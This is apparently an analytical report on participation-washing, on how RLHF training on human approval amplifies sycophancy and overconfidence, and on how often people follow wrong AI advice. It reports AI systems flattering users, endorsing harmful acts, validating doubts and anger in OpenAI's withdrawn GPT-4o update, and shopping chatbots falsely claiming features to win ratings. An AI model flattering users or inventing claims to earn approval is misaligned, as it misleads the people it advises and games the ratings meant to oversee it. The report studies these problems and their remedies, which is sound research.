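As with the council's survey, taking part in WeBuildAI could warrant trust in how the algorithm used people's views, but not in the accuracy of its data. A volunteer could check that her model matched her views, find out how many votes her group had, and see how the group ranked each recipient. She would have had a fair chance of noticing if the researchers had ignored her answers, but much less chance of noticing out-of-date poverty figures or an underestimated driving time.

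Participation can still justify more trust in a system's predictions if it leads to a correction. Residents have some reason to trust the council's risk predictions more if they know that a food-bank worker pointed out a gap in its records and the council filled it, but not if they know only that the council held a meeting.

Even trust in fairness may not extend to people who took no part. The people who eat the donated food did not build models for WeBuildAI, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from recipient organisations represented their interests instead. If someone who eats the food heard that "stakeholders" had designed the algorithm, she might assume that they included people like her.

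### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means using consultation to lend authority to decisions that an organisation has already made. Suppose the council settles on three points for each year of waiting, then surveys residents, keeps the three points whatever they answer, and announces that a thousand people took part. The announcement is true, but it gives the false impression that residents influenced the decision.

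The forecasting experiments give some reason to worry about this, since people valued a small amount of control about as much as a larger amount. If the same is true of consultation, an organisation could win acceptance while giving up almost no control. In WeBuildAI, eight participants came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard its decisions were. The charity's algorithm did use their votes, but people might feel the same sympathy after a consultation that changed nothing.

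Honest consultation can look much the same from outside. Lee and colleagues recommend that organisations wanting to keep full control collect people's views and then design the algorithm themselves. They note that publicising people's involvement can build trust and make them more likely to accept the algorithm. OpenAI, which also kept the final decision, acknowledged that people might doubt the legitimacy of its process. In such cases, the test is whether different answers would have led to a different decision. This is easier to check if the organisation says in advance what is open to change, as the council could, and publishes the answers.

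Defenders of consultation reply that it can expose errors even when participants have no power. By building the models, the food charity's staff learned that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others favoured larger ones. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One staff member saw that volunteers gave travel time less weight than she expected, and wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained. The charity would have learned this even if it had kept every decision for itself.

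This is a good argument for consulting people, but it doesn't answer the charge. A council can learn something from a survey and still mislead everyone else about who chose the points. The errors the charity's staff discovered were also mistaken beliefs about people's priorities. Participants are more likely to find a faulty prediction when they see cases they know about, but someone with power still has to correct it.

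### Would a label be enough?

Most people affected by a system will never help to design it and may only read that it was "shaped by public input". Neither WeBuildAI nor the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues tested such a label, so they don't show whether it would change how much people rely on a system.

Other experiments Irlenbusch describes suggest that a say in a system's design could make people trust it more than they should. In one, people on fixed pay used an algorithm more when the researchers described it as "human-augmented". In another, telling job applicants that AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. Irlenbusch points out that this trust is warranted only if the assessment is less biased or the procedure fairer. In a third, a company's customers agreed to share more data when consent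 forms gave them more information and control. They may have understood the consequences better, or the appearance of control may have reassured them.

Labels can also reduce acceptance. Listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as music by people, but were willing to pay much less for it once they learned AI had made it. So a label about public input may not always increase trust.

To test whether a label saying that the public shaped a system affects people's trust, researchers could give two groups the same mix of right and wrong advice and show the label to only one group. If the label made people accept more of both, it would be increasing their reliance without helping them tell right advice from wrong. A third group could read a more exact label, such as "Residents chose how much waiting time counts. They did not check the risk predictions." If this group accepted fewer wrong predictions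 than the group with the vague label, the vague label had probably led people to trust a part of the system that the public never shaped.

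## Does training on human approval make a system look better than it is?

Training a system on human ratings can make it more likeable without making it more accurate. Annotators give high ratings to answers that seem good when they read them. If they can't check whether an answer is right, they may judge it by how fluent and confident it sounds, or by whether it agrees with the person who asked. Training then makes the system produce more of whatever they rated highly.

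Researchers have most studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### How training strengthens a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and some of the original model's possible responses agree with it while others correct it. A small amount of training makes agreement more common if the reward model scores the agreeing responses higher on average than the corrections, and rarer if it scores them lower.

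The idealised version of RLHF multiplies each response's chance by exp(k × score), where a higher k means heavier training. Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.5 higher than corrections. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time if k is 2, and 65% of the time if k is 4.

The effect is much smaller when the original model rarely makes the mistake. If it agreed 1% of the time, training with k at 2 would raise that to about 3%. Most of the damage therefore occurs on questions where the original model gives mixed answers. The effect of heavier training is harder to predict from average scores, because a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score higher on average.

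### Why more annotators don't remove a shared bias

A developer might hope that mistakes in the ratings will cancel out if enough people give them. As with the jury theorem, this works only for mistakes that people make independently. Suppose each annotator's score for an answer has three parts:

score = quality + shared bias + personal noise

Averaging ratings over many annotators shrinks their individual noise towards zero but doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose a confident wrong answer deserves 6.0 out of 10 and a hedged right answer deserves 6.3. If every annotator adds 0.5 for confidence, the wrong answer averages 6.5 and ranks above the right one.

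Asking more people makes this result more certain. If the personal noise has a standard deviation of one point on each score, the chances are:

| Annotators | Chance that the wrong answer gets the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

Without the shared bias, 100 annotators would favour the right answer about 98% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one way that annotators could develop a shared bias. People who spend long periods labelling distressing material might start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. In one illustration, 20% of comparisons come from annotators in this state, which raises their chance of choosing one kind of response by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that response then moves from 50% to 53%, and collecting more comparisons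 does not reduce the shift. If k is 10, a model that originally gave two responses equally often would now give the favoured one 77% of the time.

They also calculate how much information is lost when annotators work under the same conditions. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their answers are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. This makes the average less precise, which is a separate problem from the three-point shift. All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence that any real model has the problem.

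### When a more varied panel helps

Diversity helps if some groups have the bias and others don't. In the example, if only some annotators add 0.5 for confidence, the right answer wins when they make up less than 60% of the panel. If another group distrusts confident answers and subtracts 0.5, the biases cancel out in a panel split evenly between the two groups. But variety in age, income and nationality doesn't reduce the bias if all the panel's members like confident answers equally.

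Whether a more varied panel of annotators would make a system less likely to agree with users' mistakes depends largely on why annotators reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues discuss two explanations. An annotator may share the user's mistake and so prefer the response that repeats it. In that case, the developer should recruit people with other beliefs. Or an annotator may know the user is wrong and still prefer the more supportive response. A varied panel would do little about that if most people like supportive responses.

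Balancing the panel politically wouldn't necessarily help either. Annotators could prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user supports a policy or opposes it. The model would then learn to agree with everyone, even from data that covered both sides equally.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because the rater is then the user and always shares the user's beliefs. PRISM and the French government's website both collected preferences this way. The conjecture is untested, but a developer could test it cheaply by having other people rate some of the same responses.

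### Evidence that ratings favour agreement

The idea that preference data reward agreeing with the user dates from at least 2023, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of the paper, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

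Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models also favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

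They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF training than before it.

So optimising for a reward model's scores can make a chatbot more or less honest, depending on the question. The 30–40% figure doesn't measure how often human annotators prefer a falsehood, since a reward model may score a wrong answer higher simply because it can't identify the right one. The reward models used for commercial chatbots may also behave differently from the public ones.

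### How flattering advice affects people

Chatbots giving personal advice can flatter someone without stating anything false, which is harder to identify than a factual mistake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

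That figure is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because they had to choose between two verdicts and choosing at random would have produced almost the same figure. It is more worrying that, when users described lying, breaking the law or other harmful acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the responses that took a clear position.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

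In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants in this experiment also rated the agreeing version's responses 9% higher for quality. They trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were about equally likely to call either version objective.

Part of the gap could reflect annoyance at unfair criticism, since the other version was instructed to find fault and nobody knows who was right in these real conflicts. Other experiments by the same researchers avoid some of this difficulty by asking participants to imagine themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Participants still trusted a reply that took their side more than one that matched the forum's verdict. In the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, warranted trust should fall when someone secretly makes a system worse. If the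 forum was right, participants in these experiments placed more trust in the worse reply.

Making the reply sound less human didn't reduce its effect on how people judged themselves, and neither did telling them that it came from an AI system.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Many users soon complained that it was absurdly flattering. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

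The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because users were rating answers to their own questions. It doesn't prove that the buttons alone caused the problem, since the update also involved memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

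In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A shortage of raters was not the cause, as the same statement put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked.

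OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases for bad behaviour even if users rated the model well. That would give expert testers more influence than they had in April, although someone would still have to decide when their doubts outweigh the ratings.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

None of the models Cheng and colleagues tested is current. For newer ones, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own automated audit, which scores sycophancy from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, over roughly 4,000 investigations of each.

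Both scores are close to the bottom of the scale, which is encouraging. But the company was auditing its own models, and its definition of sycophancy covers only unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology. A model that mildly endorses a bad decision when the user asks for its opinion might still get a low score. These scores also aren't comparable with the 47% and 51% in Cheng and colleagues' study, so they don't show how much models have improved since 2025.

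### Learning to sound confident

Shapira and colleagues' result applies to any feature of a response, including a confident tone. If confident answers score higher than hedged ones of the same quality, training will make the chatbot sound more confident without making it right more often.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that language models can imitate experts by using citations, a neat structure and assertive phrasing, and that they present invented facts as fluently as real ones. People may then mistake polish for reliability. But these features could come partly from the text that models first learn from, so a confident tone alone doesn't show that ratings caused it.

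Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing this in *RLHS*. They trained small chatbots to advise shoppers. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. A chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation claimed that two of them did. As training went on, customers became more satisfied with such chatbots but made worse decisions.

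### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Liang and colleagues think the trouble is that people rate advice before they know how it turns out. They have to predict the outcome, and the chatbot's own claims influence the prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making a purchase sound better than it is. Their remedy is to delay the rating:

1. A customer asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't.
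2. The customer chooses a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer may discover that the new television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome compares it with another such episode and picks the better one. The developer then trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

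Ordinary training skips the third step. With that step included, a false claim tends to disappoint the customer, so the chatbot gains less by making it. The simulation can contain mistakes, but as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying about the product.

During training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who each received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked about the products. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and could return it. The decision scored 0 if someone bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and above 0 if the product met it, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable option.

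| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot would have done better on average to buy nothing. Yet right after the conversation, they were as satisfied as people who used the honest chatbot, so a company that relied on those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Early satisfaction was significantly related to better decisions only among people who used the honest chatbot.

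This is a large improvement, but the setting was easy. Participants had made-up requirements, read pre-written responses and risked none of their own money. A buyer can quickly find out whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effects of advice about a quarrel with a friend may take months to appear. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

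The training also did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On a separate test, the chatbot invented fewer facts than before, even though it had learned only from shopping conversations. But its sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

Hindsight also can't correct an error that the simulation shares. Suppose a council's chatbot tells people they can safely stay on a friend's sofa while they wait for a flat. If the simulation relies on council records that leave out people on sofas, the advice will seem to work out well, and evaluators will approve of it. The advice is still wrong, even though the chatbot has no incentive to deceive anyone.

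### Penalties and checks

A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty from the score of responses that agree with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, agreeing responses scored 0.5 higher than corrections, so a penalty of 0.5 would cancel this advantage, and the trained model would agree 20% of the time, as the original did. Shapira and colleagues prove that their version of this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from becoming more sycophantic than the original.

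They haven't tested their version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The developer needs a detector that reliably recognizes agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. Heavy training may also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. And if the developer applies the penalty to every question, the model will learn to contradict users who are right.

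For overconfidence, the developer can have the model state how likely its answer is to be right, then penalise it by this formula:

penalty = (stated confidence − result)²

The Brier score, first used to grade weather forecasts, penalises a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.27 if it states 95%. The penalty is lowest when stated confidence matches accuracy, so training pushes the model towards calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time.

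Mixing this penalty with ratings can undo some of its benefit. If annotators' approval adds a bonus of 0.4 times the stated confidence, the same model scores best by stating 90%. A smaller bonus would do less harm, but any bonus for confidence leads to some exaggeration.

The penalty has other drawbacks. The developer needs questions with known answers, and the model may be less well calibrated on questions unlike them. Calibration also doesn't make a model knowledgeable. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt.

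Fact-checking can penalise wrong answers directly. If a check takes one point off the confident wrong answer from earlier, its average falls from 6.5 to 5.5, and the right answer scores higher. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward based on such checks still favours a user's mistake, the fault lies in the check and not in people's preferences. A program can check mathematics and much computer code, but in other fields someone may have to research each answer, which is slow and expensive. Checks also don't reduce the bias where there is nothing to look up, as when a chatbot tells a man he was right to skip his sister's wedding.

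## How often do people follow wrong advice from an AI system?

In several recent experiments, people followed about 45% to 80% of the wrong advice an AI system gave them. These rates include people who would have made the same mistake alone, so they overstate how often the system misled people. In some of these experiments, people rejected a fifth or more of the right advice.

### Why agreement rates mislead

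The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people's final answers agree with the system's. Suppose a housing officer tests the council's system on 100 old files for which the council already knows the outcome. For each one, she predicts whether the applicant became homeless within six months, looks at the system's prediction, and then gives a final answer.

| Her first answer | The system's answer | Files |
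|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

She keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it. When they disagree, she switches to the system's answer on 24 of the 30 files where the system is right and on 7 of the 10 where it is wrong. Her final answers are right on 77 files and match the system's on 91.

A colleague gives the same first answers, but he switches to the system's answer on all 30 files where the system is right and on only one where it is wrong. He agrees with the system on 91 files and is right on 89. Both officers have the same agreement rate, although he is much better at recognising bad advice.

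### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a two-part measure in 2023 that separates the two officers. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets it out, the measure uses only the cases where the person and the system first disagree and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the system right

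relative self-reliance = times the person held firm ÷ cases where the person was right and the system wrong

The first officer scores 24/30, or 0.8, for switching and 3/10, or 0.3, for holding firm. Her colleague scores 1.0 and 0.9.

Her score of 0.8 for following right advice doesn't show that she could tell good advice from bad, because she also switched 70% of the time when the advice was wrong. Someone who switched at random 80% of the time would score about 0.8 for following right advice and 0.2 for rejecting wrong advice. The two scores of anyone who can't tell good advice from bad will add up to about 1. Hers are 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, but with only 10 cases of wrong advice, the extra 0.1 could easily be luck.

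Researchers need to report both scores because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples made more correct switches than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but held firm less often than people who saw no explanation. Averaging the scores could have hidden both changes.

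The measure requires people to answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order, but a busy officer would probably look at the system's prediction first. Committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to abandon it, so the experiments could understate overreliance in ordinary use. The measure also leaves out the 10 files where the officer and the system were both wrong, and those are the errors she is least likely to discover.

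What people say about their reliance on an AI system is a poor measure of how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The Wharton School researchers ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

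In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

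The second figure, 80%, probably overstates how often the chatbot misled people. People who worked alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The change in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. People with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% of the puzzles when it was set to be wrong, 14 points fewer than people working alone. When it was set to be right, they solved 71.0%, a gain of 25 points. The average of the two is about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none.

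People's confidence is harder to defend. Those with access to the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Their trust was understandable, since they got no feedback and may have expected a good chatbot to solve short puzzles. But it was unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because it did not depend on how trustworthy this particular chatbot was.

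The averages also combine people who barely used the chatbot with people who used it more. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted it once or never, and its answers made no significant difference to their accuracy. Without a time limit, the other 315 solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 20.4% when it was set to be wrong. In both experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and follow its advice.

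Limiting people to 30 seconds per puzzle made them less accurate but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, which means they still followed more than half.

These experiments, which Shaw and Nave published as a preprint, are strong evidence that people often adopt a chatbot's answer without working through the problem. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because people already found the wrong answers tempting and participants had no warning that half of the chatbot's answers would be wrong.

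### Advice about faces

People were less inclined to follow wrong advice in the experiment reported in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction of whether it was real. The researchers had made up the predictions so that half were wrong, and told some participants that the predictions came from an AI system and others that they came from people.

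On average, participants who thought the guidance came from an AI system followed it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. The figures for supposedly human guidance were 30.2 and 16.7, and the difference between the two sources was not significant. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow advice just because it comes from a machine.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful. But people who ignore the guidance can show the same pattern. In an earlier study, people who judged such faces without guidance were right about 67% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 27 faces where it was right and 13 where it was wrong. Participants with AI guidance agreed with it on about four or five more faces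 in each case. The guidance therefore seems to have influenced them about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Consistent with this, their overall accuracy of 66% was no better than the earlier study's 67%.

Pearson and colleagues found that among people with AI guidance, those with fewer negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. They found no such link among people with human guidance. The finding fits Shaw and Nave's result about trust, but it is a correlation and appeared on only one of the questionnaire's two attitude scales.

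Participants' reports of how much they relied on the guidance were unreliable here too. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on 49.7 of the 80 faces, hardly more than the 47.9 among those who said they had used it sometimes. Some may have meant that they always considered the guidance, even if they didn't always follow it.

The table compares the two projects. The figures for puzzles cover only those on which people consulted the chatbot.

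| Task | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, first experiment | 93% | 80% |
| Puzzles, second experiment, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| Puzzles, second experiment, 30-second limit | 67% | 72% |
| Faces, guidance supposedly from AI | 76% | 45% |
| Faces, guidance supposedly from people | 76% | 42% |

The rate in another experiment falls between these two. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice on 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation, so they followed it about 60% of the time.

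Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. The same is true of 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. Professionals may do better, but they can also rely too much on a system. Pearson and colleagues describe earlier research on fingerprint examiners who used software that ranks possible matches. The examiners wrongly accepted more candidates near the top of the list and missed more true matches further down.

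### Accepting summaries without checking them

Developers often try to prevent overreliance by requiring a person to approve the system's work. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, CoSLR, which helps researchers review the published studies on a question. Language models draft the search terms, summaries and final report, and the researcher must approve the drafts at set points before the work continues.

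After a short trial, 22 of 63 users (34.9%) said they would trust the tool's summaries and reports without further checking. The approval step requires only a click, so these users could approve a review without reading the papers. Someone who later saw that a researcher had approved the review might reasonably assume that the researcher had checked it.

The survey is weaker evidence of overreliance than the experiments. It recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do, and it didn't establish how often the summaries were wrong. With only 63 users, the true share among similar people could plausibly be from about a quarter to almost half. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people have checked what they approve.

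### People who reject good advice

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Many participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments did this when they couldn't adjust the model. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people rejected about 20% of the chatbot's right answers without a time limit and 33% with one, although some people with a limit may have run out of time.

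Irlenbusch concludes from his survey of experiments that people are neither generally averse to algorithms nor generally deferential to them. They may underuse a good system because they can't see how it works, want to keep control of the decision or distrust the organisation behind it. They may also rely too much on a poor one. For example, a housing officer could ignore the council's accurate risk predictions because she distrusts the council, then accept a chatbot's mistaken summary of housing law because it reads well.

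The experiments may have had different results partly because participants knew different things about the system's errors. Participants in the forecasting experiments knew the model's average error, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave plausible answers with reasons but no error rate. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

Refusing to use an accurate system isn't always a mistake. Irlenbusch notes that people may object on principle, for example because they think a decision about someone's life should rest with a person. An applicant may know that the software predicts homelessness better and still want a housing officer to hear her case, so showing her better accuracy figures wouldn't resolve her objection.

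When a system is usually right, rejecting a small share of its right advice can do as much harm as accepting most of its wrong advice. Suppose it gives right advice on 90 of 100 questions. A person who rejects 10% of the right advice and accepts 80% of the wrong advice will reject nine right answers and accept eight wrong ones. Teaching that person to be more suspicious of all its advice could easily make the results worse.

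### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

Improving a system leaves people fewer errors to catch, but it can also make them worse at catching the rest. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that more accurate automation can strengthen users' trust and make them less critical of its output. Users are also more likely to trust output too much when it is harder to verify.

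Suppose the council's system makes a wrong recommendation in 10% of cases, and the housing officer checks every one and catches 70% of the errors. Wrong recommendations then get through in 3% of cases. The council buys a better system with an error rate of 4%. The officer finds that nearly all her checks turn up no error, so she stops checking, and all of the errors get through. The council now makes more wrong decisions than before, even though the system's error rate has fallen by more than half. If the new error rate were 2%, the council would make fewer wrong decisions even without the checks. When a better system leads people to stop checking, the improvement has to be large enough to make up for the errors they would have caught.

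Rare errors also make it hard to learn how far to trust the system. An officer who checks 10 recommendations has an 89% chance of finding at least one error if the system is wrong 20% of the time, but only an 18% chance if it is wrong 2% of the time. Even after 50 checks without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, because a system with that rate would still make no errors in 50 checks about 5% of the time. An officer who then accepts 5,000 recommendations might expect 100 of them to be wrong at an error rate of 2%, or 300 at 6%.

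Her confidence will probably keep growing as she accepts those 5,000, although she has verified only 50. Most of the errors will cause no complaint that she hears about, so each month without trouble will seem like more evidence that the system is reliable. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it has earned "calibration debt". It argues that routine success can widen the gap for a long time, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it, so the first sign of trouble may be a case with severe consequences. The paper proposes this as a framework and presents no new data on how often it happens.

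When people learn of an error, they may overcorrect. Romeo and Conti note that a failure, particularly the first, can sharply reduce trust in a system. An officer who has accepted every recommendation for a year might then reject good ones for months, even though the system's error rate hasn't changed.

People who rarely work without an AI system may also lose the skill they need to correct it. Shaw and Nave mention research on doctors who used AI during endoscopies, which reported that repeatedly deferring to the system can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. People who lose this skill would be less likely to catch the system's errors, even if they still check its output.

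The experiments on puzzles and faces could measure only what Romeo and Conti call errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If the council's software flags high-risk applicants and the officer opens only those files, she will miss any high-risk applicant it failed to flag. A good system makes this habit more tempting, because an unflagged file is usually fine.

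### When a check is worth its cost

An officer who stops checking a very accurate system isn't necessarily being lazy. A check takes time, and most checks of a good system find nothing. A check is worth making if:

error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching the error > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong, a wrong one costs £1,000 on average, and a check catches 70% of errors. The check reduces the expected loss per case from £20 to £6, so it is worth £14. If the officer's time costs £30 an hour, she can justify spending up to 28 minutes checking each case.

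If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the same check is worth only £1.40, or less than three minutes of her time. But if an error would cost £50,000, the check is worth £70 even at that rate. Checking can therefore make sense even when errors are very rare, if they are serious enough and the check is likely to find them.

An average error rate can lead the council to check the wrong cases. Suppose the system is wrong in 11% of cases with incomplete records, which make up a tenth of the total, and in 1% of the others. The overall rate is still 2%, but a check is worth £77 when the records are incomplete and only £7 otherwise. If each check costs £10, the officer should check only the cases with incomplete records.

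The rule assumes that checking never makes a decision worse. If the officer also overturns 1% of correct recommendations by mistake, and each mistake costs £1,000, the expected loss is £9.80 per case, which reduces the value of the check from £14 to £4.20. When a system is rarely wrong, nearly all the answers checked are correct, so a small tendency to reject good advice can cancel most of the benefit.

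The rule also counts only the benefit to the case being checked. Checking a few cases at random can be worthwhile even if the benefit to each case doesn't justify the time, because the council needs to learn the error rate used in the formula. And the person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the loss from a mistake. An officer saves 20 minutes by skipping a check, but the applicant may lose a home if the advice is wrong.

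### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

All these measurements rest on the assumption that somebody knows which advice was right. Benk and Sokol argue that this assumption has led researchers to misapply trust calibration, which tries to match people's trust to a system's actual trustworthiness. They think it suits "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goals are clear, but not "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable.

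A woman might ask a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. Nobody can check afterwards whether the advice was right, because nobody will know how the other choice would have turned out. Her goals may also change during the conversation. If the chatbot persuades her to care more about salary and then recommends the better-paid job, the advice will fit her preferences, but only because the chatbot changed them. Researchers need a stable standard to judge whether trust is appropriate, as Benk and Sokol point out, but here the chatbot can change that standard.

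They distinguish three levels at which a person might need help. The first is the choice itself, such as which applicant gets a flat. The second is how to make the choice: the officer could follow the system, check the records or ask a colleague. The third is what the decision is about. The officer may be choosing between two applicants when one could stay in their current home if the council helped with their rent arrears. Even an officer with perfectly calibrated trust in the ranking could overlook that option, because the ranking only compares people who need a flat.

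Benk and Sokol argue that even a better mathematical account of trust, one that includes the user's goals and the value of each outcome, works only once somebody has settled those goals and outcomes. Settling them, they say, is often the hardest part of the decision. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

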